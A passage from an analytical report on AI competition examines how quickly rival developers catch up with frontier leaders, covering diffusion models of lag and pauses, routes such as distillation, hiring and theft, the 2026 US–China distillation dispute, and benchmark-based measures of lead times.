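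Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up. He takes both figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo now belongs. The group estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

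In the simple case, these two numbers imply that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress and closes about 13% of the gap each month. After the leader halts, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs more than eight for the rest. The full model gives similar figures, 81% and 10.6%. But diffusion's share depends heavily on the assumed lag. If catch-up still takes 12 months, a lag of four months implies a share of 94% and a lag of eight months implies 58%.

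Gan's next calculations keep the follower six months behind but make it less dependent on the leader.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Pace of own research, as a fraction of the leader's at the same level and date | Catch-up time if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

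A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because compute has grown and the follower can use more than the leader had at that stage. The calendar lag alone doesn't show whether a follower would need 4.4 months or a year.

American frontier developers resemble the last row more than the first, since the largest of them have roughly similar amounts of compute. A six-month lag therefore protects a developer less against a domestic competitor than against a foreign one that depends on it. The 12-month figure may also be too long for China. It implies that the follower's research is only as productive as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and Chinese developers probably have more compute than that. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's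 compute would fall between the second and third rows and catch up in eight or nine months.

The same equation can describe a leader that speeds up, as it might with a private model. Gan shows that if the leader moves at a steady pace, the gap settles at the point where diffusion makes up the difference between that pace and the follower's own research:

settled gap = (leader's pace − follower's own research) / δ.

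Suppose the leader doubles its pace and nothing else changes. With the numbers from the simple case, the gap eventually becomes about 2.25 times as large, and the catch-up time after a halt rises from 12 months to 17. But the lag rises only from 6 months to 6.8. However fast the leader becomes, the lag can't settle above 1/δ, or about 7.5 months.

Diffusion therefore limits the lag in much the same way as a fixed release delay does, while still allowing the gap to grow. This limit depends on the assumption that diffusion closes the same share of any gap, however wide. After the doubling, the follower would have to absorb more than twice as much from the leader every month, and it may not be able to. If secrecy halved δ, the limit would rise to 15 months.

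A pause by both sides affects the capability gap, the calendar lag and the catch-up time differently. Gan supposes that leader and follower both stop improving their AI while their compute continues to double every six months. After two years the gap is unchanged. The lag has grown to 30 months, because the leader was at the follower's level six months before the pause began. Catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7, because a follower that secretly resumed its research would have 16 times as much compute as when it stopped.

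These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate what any country can do. In the catch-up calculations, the follower doesn't adapt its research to what the leader does, and compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of how the race is going.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about companies, models three developers that compete for a commercial prize, each with its own compute and private findings. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by the same factor, which compounds to 2.5 over a year. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other therefore wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Gan chose the size of this effect so that companies in the model would spend half their compute on research, and did not estimate it from real markets.

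If every company published its findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. Gan notes that a delay in publishing would give the discoverer a head start of the same length, but he doesn't model it. So neither paper covers the situation that competitive smoothing describes, in which companies with similar resources learn some of one another's secrets after a while.

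### Which measure matters

In the contest between companies, only their arrival dates affect who wins. With Gan's numbers, a four-month head start over two rivals that are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 40%, whether it makes a minor improvement or several years' worth of progress in that time. This makes sense if the first company to reach a market keeps its customers out of habit. But customers who compare two models care about what each can do today, so a four-month lead is worth more to a company when progress is fast.

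The capability gap matters when two developers' systems compete directly, as when one developer's AI looks for flaws in software that the other's AI is defending. It also matters for research, because a wider gap can mean a larger difference in research multipliers, unless diffusion offsets it. A lead that began with a release delay could therefore outlast the delay.

A developer or government considering a pause needs to know how long its rivals would take to catch up if it stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates a year, and on that basis argues that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. If that estimate is right, someone who planned a pause using the lag of four to eight months would underestimate the time available. They would overestimate it if the rival had equal compute.

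Defenders who need to know when other developers will have a dangerous capability also need an estimate of catch-up time, but usually one that assumes the leader keeps advancing. That assumption can make a large difference. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower that is keeping pace reaches the leader's current level in six months if the leader keeps advancing and in 12 months if it stops.

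Being ahead at one moment also doesn't determine who reaches a later milestone first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower breaks an agreement and advances while the leader waits out a 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6.

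Calendar lag is the best record of how well rivals have kept up so far, but it is a poor measure of how much the leader can do that they can't, because that capability gap depends on how far the leader advanced during the lag. On the 18-month path, even a one-month lag at the end corresponds to a gap of a quarter of the whole scale.

The Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. At those average speeds, a four-month lag would equal more than one year of recent progress in the first case and more than three in the second. The gap would be larger if the rival was four months behind during the fastest part of the explosion.

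Even if competition kept every lag under six months, one developer could still have far better AI than anyone else. If the leader then slowed down, its rival would catch up within months. But software can do a lot in four months on chips its owner already has. A company whose advantage depended on building factories or winning over cautious customers would have much less time to use it.

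## How discoveries and capabilities reach rivals

Gan's model combines everything a follower learns from the leader into one number, the share of the gap that closes each month. That number covers several very different routes, and automated research may widen some and narrow others.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Nothing from the leader | The idea, the experiments and the training run |
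| Re-implementation | A hint that something works, perhaps also how | The missing details and the training run |
| Hiring | Experience, including of what failed | Code, data and chips |
| Distillation | Examples of the leader's model at work | A model good enough to learn from them |
| Paid use | Research labour | Chips for experiments |
| Theft | Secrets, or the model itself | Chips to make use of them |

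In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference by inventing new techniques, copying existing ones or distilling the leader's models. A technique narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more, because an equal efficiency gain for both leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. Epoch AI concludes that all three methods together are probably not enough.

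### Finding the same idea independently

Companies that work on the same problems and read the same papers often reach the same solution, so a secret can lose its value even if it never leaks.

AI agents seem prone to such convergence. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 research runs by 18 models. Each agent tried to reduce how many training steps a small language model needs to reach a set loss. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the best human method took 2,600. They had no internet access and no information about better methods except that one existed.

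Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, closed 52%, and GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Yet almost every model found the same winning ideas. The better models experimented more carefully, repeating borderline tests and returning to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed.

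A leader whose agents find an improvement by recombining familiar ideas should expect its rivals' agents to find it too, although better agents will gain more from it. Extending this to real secrets is conjecture, because none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients resembled published ones that may have been in the models' training data. The results are also noisy. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps.

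Epoch AI doesn't expect companies with little compute to out-invent the leaders. A shortage of compute does push them to use it more efficiently, and DeepSeek has found well-known ways to do so in both model architecture and reinforcement learning. But testing new ideas takes chips, and some of the most important ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute.

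Agents could change this for experiments that need little compute. The Fable 5 run used eight chips for less than nine days, which almost any AI company could afford. But if a method's value appears only in a large training run, a rival short of chips can't test many guesses about it, however many its agents produce.

### Rebuilding a method from hints

A hint can be a product, a vague announcement or a rumour. The bare fact that something is possible is the least informative hint, but it may be the most valuable, because it shows a rival where to direct its effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first did.

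In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Outsiders knew its general design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close, scoring about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. The team built it without DeepMind's full description, since the two papers came out on the same day in July 2021.

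The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 are a closer precedent for competition between frontier developers. In January 2025, four months after o1's release, DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. On nostalgebraist's reading, however, large-scale reasoning training didn't speed up progress in Anthropic's models until about a year after it did so for OpenAI's. If both accounts are right, a developer can get a method working long before it gets the full benefit.

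It is disputed how much of R1 came from reconstructing the method and how much from copying OpenAI's outputs. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. But DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of worked reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, about level with an early o1. That is good evidence that DeepSeek had a working method of its own, though it doesn't rule out that the underlying model had earlier learned from OpenAI's outputs.

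*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 successive improvements to the training of a small language model. Without hints, they recovered less than 20% of the speed-up that people had achieved. With pseudocode, a description and a short paper, the best agent recovered 46%, but only when it started each time from the correct previous version. When it had to build on its own reconstructions, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and nothing of the third. A rival trying to rebuild a long chain of secret improvements would have the same problem.

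Those agents used models from early 2025, which are now very old. More recent results are mixed. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce the main results of 100 papers from a leading machine learning conference.

| What the paper's authors had released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
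| Data but no code | 15% |

For comparison, a human effort from 2019 reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. But the four agents ran on fairly cheap models rather than the strongest available, so their results are weak evidence of what a frontier developer's agents could do. Failed attempts used only 29% of their chip allowance on average, so compute wasn't the main obstacle. The agents' most common mistake was to write out a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

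Forcing agents to check their work may remove much of this weakness. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) didn't let an agent finish until it had recorded evidence for every result. Agents rebuilt four papers from the text and data, without the original code, in all 12 attempts, matching 158 results. This test was easier, because the agents chose which results to reproduce and what counted as a match, and some of the papers were well known and up to ten years old. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), however, describes ordinary frontier agents as good engineers that still struggle with the scientific side of replication.

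Agents do best when they can compare their copy with a working original. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild a program without its source code and match its output exactly. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, although agents also rebuilt programs that they showed no sign of having seen. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a hobbyist community that recovered games' source code closed because AI had made the work too easy.

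A secret training method is harder to rebuild than a program, because a rival sees the finished model but not the process that made it, and can test a guess only by training a model. The evidence therefore supports the claim that agents will quickly copy the software around a model, such as the tools that let it work for days. The claim that they can reconstruct a frontier training method from a hint is still mostly conjecture, though it has much more support than it did in 2025.

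Epoch AI doubts that copying could offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what worked. The leaders copy too. They read the academic literature, and they can study smaller rivals' open models more closely than those rivals can study theirs.

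### Hiring the people who know

Researchers who leave a company take with them knowledge that no paper contains, such as which promising ideas failed and which details mattered. In the best-known example, a group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest competitors. They also needed several years and a lot of money and chips, so it is impossible to say how much of Anthropic's success came from what they had learned at OpenAI.

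Hiring doesn't obviously favour companies that are behind. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about half as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but others, especially from universities, have moved to the companies with the most compute. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many months a typical hire saves a rival.

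Automation could make departing staff less useful to rivals. If agents choose the experiments and interpret the results, an employee may know that a training recipe works without knowing why, and a recipe made of 500 small changes would be hard to memorise. A developer that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people who could leave.

All this is conjecture and may be premature. People still did most of the high-level planning at OpenAI in mid-2026, so someone who left would have known the main ideas. Agents could also make employees better informed, since they can explain a colleague's experiment to anyone who is allowed to ask. A departing researcher could also take knowledge of how to organise large teams of agents, which rivals may want more than any single result.

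### Training on the leader's outputs

Companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper ones on the larger ones' answers. A former Alibaba engineer explained in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, that a rival with few chips saves by paying for each difficult answer only once, then keeping the good answers and reusing them in training.

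DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. In the table, active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests advanced science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
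| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but it kept very little on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. A copy can therefore be almost as good as the original on one test and far worse on another. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that small models trained on R1's answers did better than small models trained directly with R1's reinforcement learning method. The largest distilled Qwen model also beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning.

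Epoch AI thinks distillation does more to offset a shortage of compute than the other routes it considers. It guesses that distillation lets a company match a broad range of frontier capabilities with several times less compute, and save much more if it needs only a few skills. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could compete as if it had 40%. The evidence is patchy, and some of it comes from OpenAI's own small models, which are probably several times smaller than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons, but the small models do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

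Distillation also has limits that more examples can't remove. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, points out that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well in many environments. A rival still has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training. A company that learns mainly from its rival's outputs is also poorly placed to overtake it. In a November 2024 paper about training on o1's answers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

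### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

The political dispute is about distillation without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published on 23 February 2026, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

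Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, as Lambert guesses, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's examples for the Qwen models came to about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax's alleged collection was therefore large enough to matter a great deal, while DeepSeek's would have been useful mainly for a few skills. Usefulness doesn't depend only on volume, though, since DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

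OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. Google's involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The White House took up the issue in a memo in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They alleged, for example, that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. They judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

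China's commerce ministry responded the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that American companies use it too, and that some have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly in computing power, and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's account includes no response from the ministry to the allegation about fake accounts.

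Part of the Chinese reply fits Epoch AI's finding that spillovers run in both directions. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) shows that Beijing had already made the complaint in July. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but doesn't treat them as established. Open weights make such learning easy, and legitimate if the licence allows it. The follower probably still gains more, because there is more to learn from a stronger model.

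Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models, since Chinese researchers have described doing so in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry. It is less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them offered a measurement. Anthropic has good evidence of the traffic on its own service, but it can't see what its rivals' models would have been like without that traffic. It also has an interest in the answer, as a competitor and a supporter of export controls.

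### Distillation when the best models stay private

Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't collect answers from a model they can't query. It is less certain how many models the leaders will withhold, and for how long.

A rival could still learn indirectly from a withheld model. If the leader trains its public models on the private model's outputs, anyone who distils a public model gets some of the private model's skill. The Qwen results suggest that a model distilled this way could be quite good at mathematics but much worse at tasks that need broad knowledge. Nobody has shown how much research ability would carry over.

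After a release, however, a rival can move very fast. Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Training on the examples takes longer, but their collection had hardly paused.

Distillers are also already targeting the skills that automated research needs. According to Anthropic, MiniMax focused on agentic coding and tool use, and Moonshot on similar abilities. AsiaOne describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of coding agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams. If this also works for research, a rival gets agents that can make discoveries as well as a product that imitates the leader's.

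Providers are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The American agencies suggested subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers mistaken for distillers would unknowingly get worse answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, the alleged campaigns continued after the companies had gone public about them.

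### Renting the leader's model as a researcher

A rival can also use the leader's model for its own research. The rival then wants only the finished work, such as a faster training program, and doesn't need to train on the model's answers. This makes such use harder to detect than distillation.

In one public example, Prime Intellect, itself an AI developer, ran an experiment in which competitors' models spent days looking for better training methods. Claude Opus 4.7's toolkit cost $251. At such prices, a company that can't hire leading researchers can still buy some good engineering from a rival's model.

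Paid use is especially attractive to a company with few chips, because the agents run on someone else's. Greenblatt's rule of thumb for how labour and compute combine gives a sense of the benefit if agents do all the research. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips would advance at a tenth of the leader's pace if it ran its agents on its own chips. If it could rent as much agent labour as the leader uses, it would need its own chips only for experiments, and its pace would rise to about 35% of the leader's. This assumes that the leader sells its best model in unlimited quantities and that the rival can afford it.

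The leader would have good reasons not to sell rivals access to its best model. A model that does most of the work of research is worth more to its owner than one that only speeds up programming, and the leader can't use any chip time it sells to a rival. Paid use is therefore the route that a leader can most easily close as automation advances. The rival could still buy a slightly older model, perhaps from another company, so it would lose the difference between the two models and not the whole benefit of agents.

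### Theft

Theft ranges from employees copying files to state espionage. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. The secrets concerned how to build and run AI systems, and did not include a finished frontier model. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed economic theft and espionage alongside distillation, and warned that these methods could escalate if the Chinese state put its security services behind them.

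Automated research would make a model's weights a much more valuable target for thieves, who could use them to make new discoveries instead of only learning about past ones from stolen notes. They would get the leader's whole automated research workforce at once, without having to hire researchers, lose capability through distillation or depend on a provider who could cut off access.

The thief would still need chips to run the AI, but far fewer than a frontier developer has. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, if AI could match such researchers. With 1% of those chips, a thief could run 200,000. The low end of the estimate would give 20,000, which is still more than any frontier developer employs. Getting enough compute for experiments would be a bigger problem. If labour is a poor substitute for that compute,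 most of these agents would have little to do.

The stolen model would also start to become outdated immediately, because the leader would still have its chips, its logs of past experiments and its next model. To stay level, the thief would have to steal again or use the model well enough to keep up alone. A rival with similar compute might manage the latter, but one with a tenth as much probably couldn't. All of this is reasoning from how the systems work, as there is no known case of a rival running its research on a stolen frontier model.

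### The wait for the first hint

With reasoning models, most of the delay came before rivals had much to copy. OpenAI had been confident in the method for about 14 months when it released o1, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later. If AI agents had cut DeepSeek's four months to one, the total delay would have been 15 months instead of 18. OpenAI could have restored the 18 months by releasing o1 three months later.

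Better agents therefore help a rival shorten only the smaller part of the delay, at least when a leader can keep a method secret for as long as OpenAI did. Secrecy before release accounts for more of the delay, and automation gives a leader new reasons to stay secret for longer. Secrecy may sometimes fail, since journalists and departing employees can give rivals a hint well before any product is released.

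A leader's advantage can grow even when its methods spread faster. Suppose agents cut the time a method takes to reach a rival from 18 months to 15, but also double the pace of the leader's research. The leader then does as much research in those 15 months as it used to do in 30, so it gets further ahead before the rival has the method than it did in the original 18. A rival with equally good agents does just as much research in the meantime and may well find the method on its own. A rival that has weaker agents and can neither query nor rent the leader's best model would depend much more on hiring people and stealing secrets.

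## How long rivals have taken to catch up

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to how long a typical lead lasts than famous cases of copying, because anyone can look up when a public model first reached a given score. The famous cases are a poor guide because people remember the fastest and the slowest.

### Lags in 2026

Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The table uses scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the calendar time between each developer's best model and the first public model that scored at least as high.

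| Developer | Points behind the best, end of 2025 | Points behind the best, mid-August 2026 | Best model by mid-August | Its lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.1 | 0 | Claude Fable 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.8 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 |
| Moonshot | 9.0 | 5.2 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 5.4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | 10.3 | 6.1 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.9 |
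| SpaceXAI | 8.2 | 6.3 | Grok 4.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | 8.6 | 7.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.2 |
| Meta | 22.0 | 7.3 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Z.AI | 11.1 | 10.5 | GLM-5.2 | 6.9 |

Seven of the nine developers moved closer to the top during those months, as competitive smoothing predicts. A developer's nationality mattered less than one might expect, since the Chinese developer Moonshot had a shorter lag than Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. The widest gap in the table separates Anthropic and OpenAI from the rest.

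The scores are imprecise. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or about two months either side of the central estimate. The timing also slightly favors the followers in August, because the record was nine weeks old by the middle of that month, compared with three weeks at the end of 2025, which gave them six more weeks to narrow the gap. Google's best model in August was one of its smaller "Flash" models.

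Epoch AI compared the best US and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. The Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The lag for Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, is near the short end of that range.

The measured lag can vary by months depending on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used a preliminary score to estimate that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's index. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the same model was about a month and a half behind. Kimi K3 was the best model at designing web pages, but in Epoch's early results on hard mathematics it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

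News reports usually give the gap between the US and China as a percentage, which is harder to interpret than a time lag. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure six months earlier was lower. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. A small percentage can also represent months of progress. Kimi K3 scored about 3% below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index, a gap that takes the frontier more than four months to cover.

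Open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. They also report an average gap of 8 points, which the frontier would take almost seven months to gain at its trend rate of 14 points a year. Faster progress at the frontier that spring explains only part of the difference between seven months and four. If their method counts a near match as a match, the true lag is longer than four months.

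In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses that the lags have been fairly stable because the gap in compute hasn't changed much either. It thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, given export controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

### Changes of first place

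From September 2024 until the end of 2025, OpenAI lost first place on Epoch's index only briefly. Google took the lead on 31 March 2025 and held it for 16 days, then took it again in November and held it for 23 days.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic competed for the lead. Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro on 9 June by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. OpenAI regained the lead in September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to the model, said it was "cleanly beating" Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on many measures. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November. Eight days after its release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

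The lead changed hands three times in 2026, or five times counting Claude Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. The longest lead since June lasted about three months.

Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-6.2 Astra before Anthropic released its own model eight days earlier. The tie is good evidence that the two companies were almost level in November. It isn't evidence that a developer who had fallen behind could catch up in a week, and it doesn't show how much either company had learned from the other. A company with a nearly finished model can also launch it earlier than planned when a rival takes the lead, which makes public leads look shorter than they would if each company released models on a fixed schedule.

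### A study of 106 releases

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. It uses LM Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

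The main analysis covers 12 developers between March 2024 and September 2026. Whenever a developer's top-rated model changed, Raman and colleagues recorded how far the old model had been behind the best rival in each of eight categories, and how much higher the new model scored. This gave them 848 pairs of gaps and improvements from 106 changes of model. They then fitted the equation

improvement = β × gap + a constant for each developer and category + a constant for each category and quarter.

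The constants remove lasting differences between developers and anything that raised everybody's ratings in a given quarter. The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. A gap 10 points larger than usual for a developer was therefore followed by 4.8 points more improvement than usual. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

Regression to the mean could produce such a result without any catching up. If voters happened to underrate the old model, the gap would look too large, and so would the improvement when the next model got a fairer rating. When Raman and colleagues corrected for the published uncertainty of the ratings, the slope fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 individual votes at random into two halves and rated each model once from each half. In this test, noise alone produced a slope of about 0.1, far less than 0.48.

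These checks rule out luck in the voting, but not real variation in model quality. Suppose a developer is 50 points behind the leader on average, and each of its models is randomly better or worse than that. A weak model leaves a large gap, and the next model will probably be a big improvement because it is more typical. The slope would then be 1, even though the developer stays 50 points behind on average. If half of each deviation carried over to the next model, the slope would be 0.5, almost exactly what the study found.

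Two other results fit this explanation. When Raman and colleagues separated the developer's own weakness from the rival's strength, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger next model. That is surprising if followers improve by learning from the leader, although the constants for each quarter may hide some of the effect. The slope rose to 0.95 when they compared categories within a single release. Developers seem to repair their own weak spots, which is different from closing an overall gap.

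The slope rose from 0.46 in 2025 to 0.85 in 2026. The 2026 estimate rests on 41 releases, or three or four per developer. With so few, it is hard to tell what is usual for each developer, which tends to push the slope up. The rise therefore may not mean that AI agents helped developers catch up faster.

Developers can also train their models to please voters. A company that sees a low rating for creative writing can adjust its model's tone and layout, and its rating will rise even if the model is no better at research. Such tuning would produce the same pattern in the ratings as real catch-up. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition on the leaderboard caused the improvements.

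Their evidence on the spread of ratings is more useful. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Random ups and downs don't narrow gaps across the whole field like this. But voters may have become less able to tell good models apart. If the ten best models all answer an everyday question well, people will vote almost at random and the ratings will bunch together, even if one of the ten is far better at designing experiments.

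### The jump in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether one developer can suddenly get ahead, because many people saw it as a break with the trend when Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

The jump was small on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI's table has no score for the model, but analysts converted Anthropic's own figures and got about 161, with a range of 158 to 166 in scaling01's version. Epoch AI's trend line was at 159.5 that day, so the model was about six weeks ahead of the trend. It was nearly three months ahead if measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had access, but that comparison is unfair to other developers because the trend line uses public release dates and they had unreleased models too.

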